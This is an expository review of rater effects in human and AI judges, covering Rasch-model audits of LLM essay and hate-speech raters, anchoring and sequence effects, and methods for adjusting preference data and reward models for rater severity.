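Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which the analyst can compare with a band of effects too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention −0.18 to 0.18 logits as a common choice for this band. These logits describe the odds of scoring above a level, while the MFRM's describe the odds of a single step. The severe rater's drop from 1.88 to 1.58 is 0.4 logits in the MFRM, but about 0.6 in the odds of scoring at least 2.

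Analysts can also use the fitted model to find out why raters disagree. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, but it rose substantially when they removed each grader's average leniency or severity and simulated the scores again. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from consistent differences in strictness. An analyst could remove the estimated effect of a prior score in the same way, to see how much of the agreement between two judges came from both having seen that score.

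All of the paper's examples use simulated data, and most have no term for individual texts or questions. A study of anchoring would need a term for each text. Even if every text appears in every condition, leaving out differences in quality between texts underestimates the effect, in logits, on any single text.

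## What have audits of AI raters found?

LLM judges differ from one another in severity far more than trained human raters do, and the same judge can be harsh on one task and lenient on another. These findings come from audits that measured the rater effects of several models under ordinary prompts, with no number added to the context.

### Twelve judges of student essays

In the broadest audit, from August 2026, Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores. Twelve AI judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people scored every essay. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, has no English results because its provider withdrew access midway through the study. The judges graded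 each essay at least three times.

The table shows how far each judge's average score lay above or below the human average.

| Judge | Portuguese essays (points out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores (Portuguese) | English essays (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
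| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | no data |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human scores, but it marked the Portuguese essays 147 points too low. A model's severity in one language also does not carry over to the other. Llama 3.3 70B was 219 points more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Portuguese essays but slightly harsher on the English ones.

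The English results are better evidence than the Portuguese ones that these judges are harsher than people, because the Portuguese human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and it is unknown who graded which essay. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it, depending on the set of essays. The averages of eleven judges will spread more widely than those of two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was 8 to 15 times the one implied by the trained pair.

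Rewording the rubric changed how the judges ranked by severity. The rankings before and after the change agreed closely for the Portuguese essays (Kendall's tau = .89) but only moderately for the English ones (.56).

Severity may also depend on how good the essay is. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This pattern could reflect centrality or errors in the human scores, because the essays with the highest scores include many that a generous person graded. To avoid this problem with the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted them by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale in two of the four sets of essays, but the effect disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth.

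### Where the variance comes from

Because every judge graded every Portuguese essay several times, Sunkavalli could divide the variance of the scores among its sources, as in generalizability theory.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge and essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
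| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The "judge and essay" row covers disagreements about particular essays that remain after allowing for each judge's severity. These disagreements matter nearly as much as severity, and subtracting a constant from a harsh judge's scores does not remove them.

In these figures, extra calls reduce error more when they go to different judges than when they repeat the same one. The last four rows add up to 9,641, so a single call to a randomly chosen judge has a typical error of 98 points (the square root of that sum), relative to the average of all such judges. Unlimited calls to the same judge would remove only the last row, leaving an error of 88 points. One call to each of four judges reduces the error to 49 points.

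### New versions of old judges

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. The table includes quadratically weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Older and newer judge | Change in scores (points) | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | .51 → .51 | .32 → .36 |
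| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | .51 → .53 | .36 → .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | .55 → .56 | .36 → .35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 → .50 | .18 → .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 → .53 | .38 → .38 |

All five changes in severity were too large to be due to chance. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer can't predict the next version's severity from the last change.

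Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human scores, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. The correlation rose slightly when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, even though scores fell by 133 points, so it did not reveal the change in severity.

Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed to the shifts. The cause makes little difference to a developer, because the scores change either way.

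### Two predictions that did not hold up

Another preregistered test checked whether severity distorts rankings of the judges themselves. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, below the 0.107 threshold for significance that Sunkavalli obtained by shuffling the corrections among the judges at random.

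The test was too weak to show that severity does not change rankings. The best and worst judges differed by only 0.20 in weighted kappa across all the Portuguese essays, and a reversal counted only if it was more than half that size.

The halo result is also unsettled. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's residuals on different sub-scores, a residual being the difference between the actual score and the one the MFRM predicts. The correlation averaged .26 for the judges and .15 for trained human raters, which just met the preregistered criterion for excess halo. However, the judges scored Portuguese essays, while the humans scored English essays with different sub-scores.

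Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, using the same sub-score categories, and the comparison reversed. In one set of essays, the median judge had a correlation of .19, while the two human raters had .36 and .47. In the other set, the median judge had .37 and the human raters had .53 and .59. But the same human scores had given correlations of only .00 to .26 when the analysis included no judges.

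The makeup of the panel probably explains the jump. The analysis includes eleven judges and only two people, so the judges largely determine each essay's estimated quality. A person who thinks better of an essay than the judges do will have positive residuals on every sub-score, which looks like halo. The second comparison may therefore overstate the human raters' halo, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

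### Nine models rating hateful comments

Essay judges tend to be severe, but Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models they tested on hate speech were less severe than the median human rater, meaning that the models called comments hateful more readily. They measured severity on a scale built from 11,143 people's ratings of social-media comments.

The severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater whose severity was 0, GPT-5.4 had 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers, and Llama 3.3 70B had 3.6 times the odds. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to rate comments as less hateful, with a correlation of .52 between severity and general capability.

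A model's severity varies from question to question. All nine models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity would predict, but most were less ready to label a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. About 88% of people and of models rated one comment about disabled people as violent. Three-quarters of the people also rated it as calling for genocide, but only one of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally than people do.

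The models' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, even though the models mostly agreed with one another. On the violence question, their Krippendorff's alpha was .76, compared with .70 among people (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Models can easily agree and still have disordered thresholds if nearly all of them answer either "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree", because the answers in between are then hardly ever the most likely ones.

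People have this problem too. The human scale's creators had already merged the five possible answers to each of these three questions into two because the scale worked better that way.

Severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments to test each of the nine models on 14 groups. In 82 of the 126 combinations, the model's severity toward the group differed significantly from its overall severity. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity would predict, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. The more capable models generally rated comments about Black people as less hateful than predicted, and the less capable models rated them as more hateful.

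These comparisons use the human ratings as the standard, so they cannot show whether the models rate comments about Muslims too severely or the human raters rate them too leniently. Either way, a correction that gives each model a single severity would be wrong for many of the groups.

Despite these differences, the models ranked the comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the models' ratings alone, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at .92.

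### Ten models and two examiners

A much smaller audit compares models with individual human raters. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten models and two certified human raters use a 0–6 scale to score 120 texts by 30 American college students of Chinese. The models ranged from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1.

For overall scores, the two human raters had severities of −0.81 and −0.20 logits, where higher values mean harsher scoring. Eight of the ten models fell between −0.37 and 0.23, a range no wider than the gap between the two human raters. OpenAI's o1 was harsher, at 0.50, and Gemini 2.0 was far harsher, at 1.25. Gemini 2.0's scores averaged 2.5, while the two human raters' scores averaged 3.5 and 3.9.

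A model's severity rank among the raters also changed with the criterion. DeepSeek V3 was the third most lenient of the twelve raters when scoring whether students had completed the task (−0.30), but the second harshest when scoring their use of language (0.54).

The two human raters had infit values of about 0.6, which Jiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of centrality. A less worrying explanation is that three of the models were erratic, with infit values of about 1.4, which makes a careful rater look too predictable by comparison.

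On each of the four writing tasks, at least one model agreed with one of the two human raters better than the raters agreed with each other. This is weak evidence of good agreement, because it relies on the best of 20 comparisons, each based on only 30 texts. One of the raters had also used previously scored samples to prepare the models. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn in the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, that the sample is too small to rank the models.

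### Do people and judges find the same texts hard?

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, from October 2026, leaves severity aside and looks at which texts are hard to grade. The researchers had 17 open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They fitted one MFRM to the models' scores and another to the scores of eight people, then measured how far the ratings strayed from what each MFRM expected. For a summary $i$ and a criterion $d$ with $R$ raters, this "residual hardness" is

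$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |x_{rid} - E_{rid}|.$$

Suppose the MFRM predicts that three raters will give 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and they actually give 2, 5 and 4. The residual hardness is the average absolute difference, (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5)/3 = 1.0.

The people's and the models' estimates of a summary's quality had a correlation of .37, while their estimates of residual hardness had a correlation of only .15. With only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to .69 for quality but stayed at .09 for hardness. The rise for quality fits Narayanan's finding, described earlier, that a judge's scores hardly correlated with crowdworkers' ratings.

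Part of the gap may be statistical noise. Each human quality estimate uses 32 ratings (eight people rating four criteria), whereas each hardness value uses eight. Averaging the hardness values over the four criteria, so that both measures use 32 ratings, raises the correlation for hardness from .15 to .28, which is closer to .37 but still below it. The researchers could estimate the remaining noise by calculating hardness separately for two halves of the human panel and checking how well the halves agree.

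The differences between criteria are harder to explain away. The researchers counted a rating as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that panel. Judging whether the article supported the summary's claims was hard for the models 75% of the time and for people 51% of the time. Judging coherence was hard for the models 35% of the time and for people 57%. People who check a judge's work could therefore concentrate on factual support, where a text that looks easy to them may be hard for the judge.

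### Typos and line breaks

Choi and colleagues applied their measure of prompt consistency, described earlier, to seven judges. For each version of the prompt, they calculated how much quality varied among texts with the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of these figures across versions by their mean, and treated a result of 0.10 or less as consistent. They also required a reliability of at least .70, meaning that uncertainty accounted for at most 30% of the variance in estimated quality.

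No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on 6 of the 14 criteria for summaries and chatbot answers, and Qwen3-30B on none. GPT-4o-mini scored an excellent 0.04 when judging the relevance of summaries but 0.92 when judging whether the source supported them. These figures are imprecise because each prompt had only four versions. The four versions did not include a second run of the original prompt, so some of the variation may not come from the wording.

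None of the judges was consistent when grading generated images, yet their reliability was high, at .80 to .96. Their correlations with human ratings were close to zero, which shows that a judge's scores can be reliable without reflecting what people mean by quality.

More detailed instructions often helped. On the naturalness of chatbot answers, GPT-4o's figure fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned step by step. Choi and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps further, but it made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria. Lengthening the scale from three points to five raised reliability, but extending it to seven did not consistently raise it further.

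### Why some audits find severity and others leniency

The audits of essay scoring suggest that AI raters are severe, but the hate-speech audit and a study of teachers' comments are exceptions. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) compared GPT-4 with three trained people and an older machine-learning system. The raters decided whether science teachers' written comments on classroom videos showed certain kinds of insight. GPT-4 was the most lenient of the five raters, and the older system was the most severe.

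| Audit | Material | Human raters | Models more severe than the human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Portuguese essays | Graders on practice websites | 11 of 12 |
| Sunkavalli | English essays | Two trained raters | 11 of 11 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Texts in Chinese (overall score) | Two certified raters | 8 of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Comments on lessons | Three trained raters | 0 of 1 |
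| Sachdeva and Boudol | Hateful comments | The median of a large crowd | 0 of 9 |

Some of the disagreement arises because a high score is favorable on an essay scale but unfavorable on a hatefulness scale. A model that is quick to find fault would therefore give essays low scores and comments high ones, making it look severe in the first case and lenient in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this description, since it marked essays down and was also more likely than the median person to call comments hateful. Llama 3.3 70B does not, since it gave higher scores than people did to both the Portuguese essays and the comments, but much lower scores to the English essays.

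An AI rater's severity can depend on the task, even when a high score always means praise. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater of teachers' comments but was more severe than both people who scored the Chinese texts. Raters also differ more in severity when a task leaves room for interpretation. The variance in severity was 0.25 when Yang and colleagues asked what a teacher had noticed about the students' ideas, and 6.34 for the more interpretive question of what the teacher had noticed about the response to those ideas. The second figure comes from only five raters, and much of it is due to GPT-4's unusual leniency on that question.

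A rubric's format can change how severely a judge scores the same texts. Sunkavalli had judges give some of the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five sub-scores. Depending on the judge, severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction and 0.41 in the other.

Whether an AI rater seems lenient or severe also depends on which human raters it is compared with. In the audit by Jiao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a severity of −0.30, slightly more lenient than one examiner and clearly more severe than the other. Using the panel's average as the zero point is also confusing, because the models had pulled that average towards severity. DeepSeek V3, at −0.10, was therefore more lenient than the average rater but more severe than both examiners.

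In the hate-speech audit, more capable models were more severe, but Sunkavalli's five comparisons show no steady trend in severity from older to newer versions. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's severity on the actual task, using the same rubric and model version, against the people whose standard the judge is supposed to apply.

### What the audits cannot say about anchoring

None of these audits can show how strongly the judges anchor on numbers in the context, because none of them varied such a number at random. In the notation used earlier, judge $j$ has a severity of $\rho_j + \kappa_c + \varphi_{jc}$ under prompt condition $c$. If all the ratings come from one condition, an audit can estimate only the sum of these three terms.

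This matters most when the prompt contains scored examples. Jiao and colleagues gave their models previously scored samples, and Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 three labeled answers. A judge that would otherwise give three texts a 3, a 4 and a 5 will give them 2.73, 3.46 and 4.19 if a reference score of 2 pulls its ratings with a weight of 0.27. An audit would record severity and some centrality, although both effects come from the reference score and would vanish without it. Fit statistics would not reveal the problem, because a constant pull affects every rating in the same way.

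An audit can also mistake anchoring for halo when a judge writes several scores in one answer, as Sunkavalli's judges did with the five sub-scores of a Portuguese essay. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the correlation between residuals. But separate calls both hide the earlier scores and make the judge read the essay afresh for each score, so the drop does not show whether anchoring or halo caused the correlation.

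In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges graded each essay in a separate call, so the order effects that Mignemi and colleagues model cannot have carried over from one essay to the next.

Adding a randomized condition to an audit would cost little. Sunkavalli made 110,571 calls for about $460. Putting a random prior score in the prompt for 200 of the essays, and calling each of twelve judges three times per essay, would add 7,200 calls and cost about $30 at the same average price.

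## Can rater effects be removed from preference data?

Developers can remove rater severity from preference data, and severity does not affect comparisons in which one person judges both responses. Effects that depend on what a response contains, or on when the rater saw it, are harder to remove. Some apparent rater effects are real differences in values.

### How severity reverses a preference

Rater severity affects preference data when a developer builds preferences from separate ratings by different people. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 4.0 and 3.6. A rater who is 0.8 points too harsh gives the first 3.2, and a rater who is 0.3 points too lenient gives the second 3.9, so the developer records a preference for the worse response.

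Such reversals can be common. If severities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a response that is 0.4 points better than another gets the lower rating 29% of the time, even if the raters make no other errors. If it is a full point better, it gets the lower rating 8% of the time.

If the developer assigns raters at random, the reversals favor no particular kind of response and mainly weaken the learned preferences. But if a harsh rater scores mostly one system's responses, the reversals go against that system, and the reward model can learn to give that system's style lower scores.

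The simplest remedy is to compare only ratings from the same person. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for a dataset on psychiatric care. Eight clinicians rated each question's five possible answers from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded a preference whenever a clinician rated one answer above another, and none when the ratings tied.

Developers who need to compare ratings from different people can use a many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) to estimate each rater's severity, provided that shared texts link the raters. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 4,068 claims from AI-written veterinary advice. Three annotators rated how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. They were about equally severe overall, but their thresholds between rating levels differed substantially. The researchers averaged the thresholds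 and calculated the score expected from a typical annotator.

Severity estimates contain errors too, so some reversals will remain. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points, 17% of pairs with a true gap of 0.4 will still be ranked in the wrong order. Correcting for severity also leaves other noise in the ratings. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analyzed ratings of math lessons by 63 trained experts who met every two weeks to standardize their scoring. On four criteria, differences between teachers accounted for only 9% to 15% of the variance, even after differences in severity were excluded.

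Direct comparisons can also reflect raters' scale habits if raters record how strong each preference is. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, seven annotators compared pairs of videos on a three-level scale. One chose "clearly better" for 61% of pairs and "slightly better" for 34%, and rarely used the third level. If a developer gave more weight to clear preferences, this annotator would have more influence than colleagues who used "clearly better" sparingly.

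### Annotators and their own earlier ratings

Human annotators' ratings also depend on the ratings they have just given. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this with a regression:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{error}.$$

$Y_t$ is a worker's rating of the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is the same worker's previous rating, and $G_t$ is a trusted rating of the current item. If workers judge each item independently, $\beta_1$ is zero. It is positive if ratings move towards the previous one and negative if they move away from it.

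The effect occurred in both directions. When workers scored machine translations, $\beta_1$ was 0.030 for reliable workers and 0.192 for those who had failed quality checks. When workers decided which of two events had happened first, it was −0.567 for reliable workers. That coefficient comes from a logistic regression, so the odds of giving an answer were 43% lower if the worker had just given that answer than if they had just given the other one. Workers may have compared each item with the previous one, or expected the two answers to alternate.

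Choosing between two responses is similar to choosing between two events, so raters may show the same tendency to alternate between left and right. Randomizing which side each response appears on would keep this tendency from systematically favoring either response, but it would still add noise to the labels.

Averaging over workers reduced the order effect only partly, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order and so shared the bias. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one, and the gap was still 0.12 after averaging 15 workers. The comparison does not adjust for quality, so part of the gap may arise because better translations happened to follow highly rated ones. On the other hand, the regression probably understates the effect for translations, because its "trusted" rating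 was an average over workers who had seen that same order and so contains some of the bias.

Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker, which turns a shared bias into independent errors that average out. Practice may also help. Among reliable workers, the coefficient for translations fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 to 0.015 in the last third.

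*AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) examined 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate program. The more decisions a reviewer had made since last accepting someone, the less likely they were to accept the next applicant (correlation −0.25). The correlation was −0.22 in a second dataset, in which 90 crowd workers read product reviews and decided whether the products interested them.

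This is weak evidence of anchoring, because differences in reviewers' severity produce the same correlation. Suppose half the reviewers accept 10% of applicants, the other half accept 50%, and none are influenced by their earlier decisions. The strict reviewers have longer runs of rejections and accept fewer people, so over long sequences the correlation between run length and acceptance is −0.22. Researchers would need to account for each reviewer's severity before attributing the pattern to anchoring.

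The first correction used a classifier to overturn some of the reviewers' decisions after long runs of rejections, which raised agreement with the admissions committee by about 2%. But the classifier was trained on the committee's decisions and matched them at least 98% of the time, while the reviewers matched 84% of rejections and 90% of admissions. Replacing randomly chosen reviewer decisions with the classifier's would probably have raised agreement too.

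Their other correction changed the order in which crowd workers saw the product reviews. An algorithm chose each next review to offset the influence of earlier ones, which raised agreement with the reviewers' own star ratings, treated as the correct answers, by more than 7%. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised it by 3%. The star ratings are an imperfect standard, however, because a worker can reasonably have no interest in a book that the reviewer loved.

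*Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) provides better evidence because its experiments controlled which reviews people saw first. Across 17 experiments, 1,640 annotators rated how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5. Those who started with very positive reviews gave later reviews lower scores, and those who started with very negative ones gave later reviews higher scores. The paper calls this anchoring, but the scores moved away from the first reviews, which resembles a contrast effect.

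Toker and colleagues then added three warm-up reviews, whose scores they discarded. The best sequence was a review that was not extreme, then a very negative one, then a neutral one. It reduced the average error from 0.58 to 0.47 points, while three random warm-up reviews reduced it only to 0.54. The same rules worked for hotel reviews, where the error fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

The researchers measured error as distance from the average annotator's score, after subtracting the part caused by rounding to whole numbers. The warm-up therefore brings annotators' scores closer to the average, which improves them only if the average is correct.

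Ratings move towards earlier ones in some tasks and away from them in others, so subtracting a fixed share of the previous rating as a standard correction would make some data worse. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator works in both cases.

### Second examiners who can see the first mark

A judge with a prior score in its prompt is most like an examiner who re-marks a paper with the first examiner's marks still on it. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark copies of 200 exam scripts, half of which still showed the original marks and comments. Removing them considerably changed how closely the marks agreed.

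*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a Cambridge Assessment study of English and Classical Greek exams, reports that examiners agreed more when the second could see how the first had marked the script. It offers two explanations: the annotations helped the second examiner find the best mark, and the first marks influenced the second examiner.

Agreement alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the annotations helped, the second examiner's marks should also be closer to those of a trusted panel that never saw the annotations. Similarly, when a data company's senior annotators check labels with the first annotator's choice on the screen, high agreement between the two is not evidence that the labels are reliable.

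### Adjusting the ranking of 19 summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the MFRM to ratings from OpenAI's summarization research. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of news articles on four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. OpenAI had collected these ratings to evaluate the finished systems, not to train the reward model.

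Three raters (4, 10 and 12) were mostly severe, and three others were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also showed strong centrality. For summaries scored by two raters, weighted kappa was only .31 to .50, depending on the criterion.

Adjusting for rater effects changed the ranking. Among the trained models, T5 had the highest average rating, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how good the systems are, and that some systems looked strong only because lenient raters had scored them.

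The new ranking may not be right, because the researchers fitted a separate model for each system. Every such fit has its own zero point. If the program sets the average severity in each fit to zero, it measures each system's summaries against that system's own raters. An invented example shows the consequence:

| | True quality (logits) | Average severity of its raters | Estimate from a separate fit |
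|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

System A is better but ranks second because its raters were harsher. The adjustment can correct for differences in harshness among the raters of one system, but not for one system's panel being harsher than another's. Setting each system's average quality to zero instead would be worse, because every system would then have the same average.

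Separate fits would be comparable if the same raters had scored every system in the same proportions. The paper reports that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which would nearly meet this condition. But a harsh rater would then have lowered every system's average about equally, so severity could hardly explain a large change in the ranking. The overlap cannot have been complete, though, because 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article, too few to cover all 19 summaries.

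The change may instead come from the thresholds, which the researchers estimated separately for each rater and each system, sometimes from few ratings. Rater 10 was one of the main raters of the system that rose to the top. Repeating the analysis without this rater would show how much the result depends on one person.

The researchers tried to put all the systems in one model, with a facet for the system, but could not estimate that model. Every summary belongs to one system, so adding 1 to a system's quality and subtracting 1 from the quality of each of its summaries leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Khamboonruang's analysis of school classes had a similar problem. The system facet is unnecessary, though, because a single model with one severity per rater would place all the summaries on the same scale, and a system's quality would be the average of its summaries.

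The adjusted ranking can be checked more simply, without a Rasch model. For every article where one rater scored summaries from both T5 and a human-feedback model, subtracting the T5 score from the other score cancels the rater's severity. If the human-feedback model scores higher on average, the adjusted ranking is probably right about those two systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their analysis as a proof of concept.

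### Adjusting rewards to each rater

Another approach leaves the ratings alone and adjusts the output of a reward model to fit each rater. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, assumes that rater $j$ gives response $i$ the score

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j r_i + \beta_j + \text{error},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. The offset $\beta_j$ is the rater's general level, so a severe rater has a low one. The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points by which the rater's score rises for each unit of reward, so a rater who uses only the middle of the scale has a small one.

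With only a few ratings per person, a separate line for each rater fits noise. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average for all raters, which statisticians call shrinkage. If $\hat\alpha_j$ is the rater's own estimated slope and $\bar\alpha$ the average slope, the new estimate is

$$\tilde\alpha_j = \omega_j \hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\bar\alpha, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

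Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across raters and $V_j$ is the error variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 4, the average slope is 8, and two raters both have an estimated slope of 12. For a rater with many ratings and an error variance of 1, the weight is 0.8 and the new slope is 11.2. For a rater with few ratings and an error variance of 12, the weight is 0.25 and the new slope is 9. The offset is adjusted in the same way.

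Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The table gives the typical error in predicting new ratings by the same 1,394 people.

| Adjustment to the reward model's output | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

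PEBS reduces the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for all raters, while fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage reduces it by 7.0%. Most of the benefit comes from the offsets, since shrinking them alone gives a 7.5% reduction. This part of the gain remains even when the rewards are randomly shuffled, because it requires only that some raters generally give higher scores than others.

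PEBS adjusts a reward model's scores for each person by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. This keeps each person's rewards in the same order, so accuracy on preference pairs was 68.34% with or without the adjustment, and best-of-n selection would not change either. The method is useful for predicting an individual's score or applying a cut-off, but it does not remove rater effects that the reward model has learned from its training data.

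Raj also used the adjusted rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 8.8 for Llama-3-8B. The gain may come from replacing human choices with the reward model's labels rather than from the rater adjustment, because adjusted and unadjusted rewards give the same label when the same person rated both responses in a pair. Relabeling with unadjusted rewards would test this.

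The method also needs enough ratings from each person. It beat the single line with five or more ratings per person but did worse with around three. Even with the full data, predictions got worse for 28.1% of people. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, the error more than doubled with two of four base models, although the offsets and slopes there were per prompt rather than per person.

### Rater terms in the Bradley–Terry model

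A developer can also include rater effects while estimating preferences. Lamparth and colleagues gave each clinician $a$ an offset $\gamma_a$ and a slope $\alpha_a$ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the value of answer $i$. The slope describes how sharply a clinician distinguishes between answers. If one answer leads by 2, a clinician with a slope of 1 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 prefers it 73% of the time. Fitting the model gives less weight to the second clinician's choices, much as Uto and Ueno's consistency term does for ratings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) likewise estimates a quality for each rater within a Bradley–Terry model.

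The offset is harder to interpret. Both ratings came from the same clinician, so severity cancels and cannot explain the offset. Suppose two answers are equally good and the offset is 0.5. The formula gives answer $i$ a 62% chance of winning, but if the computer lists the pair in the opposite order, the formula gives answer $j$ that 62% chance instead. Lamparth and colleagues shuffled the answers on the screen, so it doesn't make sense to interpret the offset as a preference for whichever answer appeared first.

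The model restricts slopes to between 0.5 and 2 and offsets to between −3 and 3, with a penalty for slopes that move away from 1 and offsets that move away from 0. These constraints are meant to keep it from attributing real disagreement to rater effects. The final preference probabilities use only the values of the answers.

To test the model, Lamparth and colleagues checked how high it ranked the answer that each question's author considered best. That answer was always in the top three of five when the model included the rater terms, but it came last on at least one question when the model left them out. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is not ideal, since they designed the questions to have several defensible answers.

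A slope can also give too little weight to a careful annotator, because the model estimates it from agreement among annotators and has no measure of who is right. Suppose most annotators prefer confident answers, right or wrong, and one annotator checks the facts. That annotator often disagrees with the majority, so the model assigns them a low slope and gives their choices less weight.

### Raters under strain

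Raters' preferences may also change as they work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a "rater state shift", in which people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Unlike severity, this shift would favor one response over the other.

If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by $\delta$, the recorded probability is

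$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the shift. Suppose two responses are equally good, 20% of labels are affected, and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points. The comforting response then wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, which gives it a lead of 0.12 in reward.

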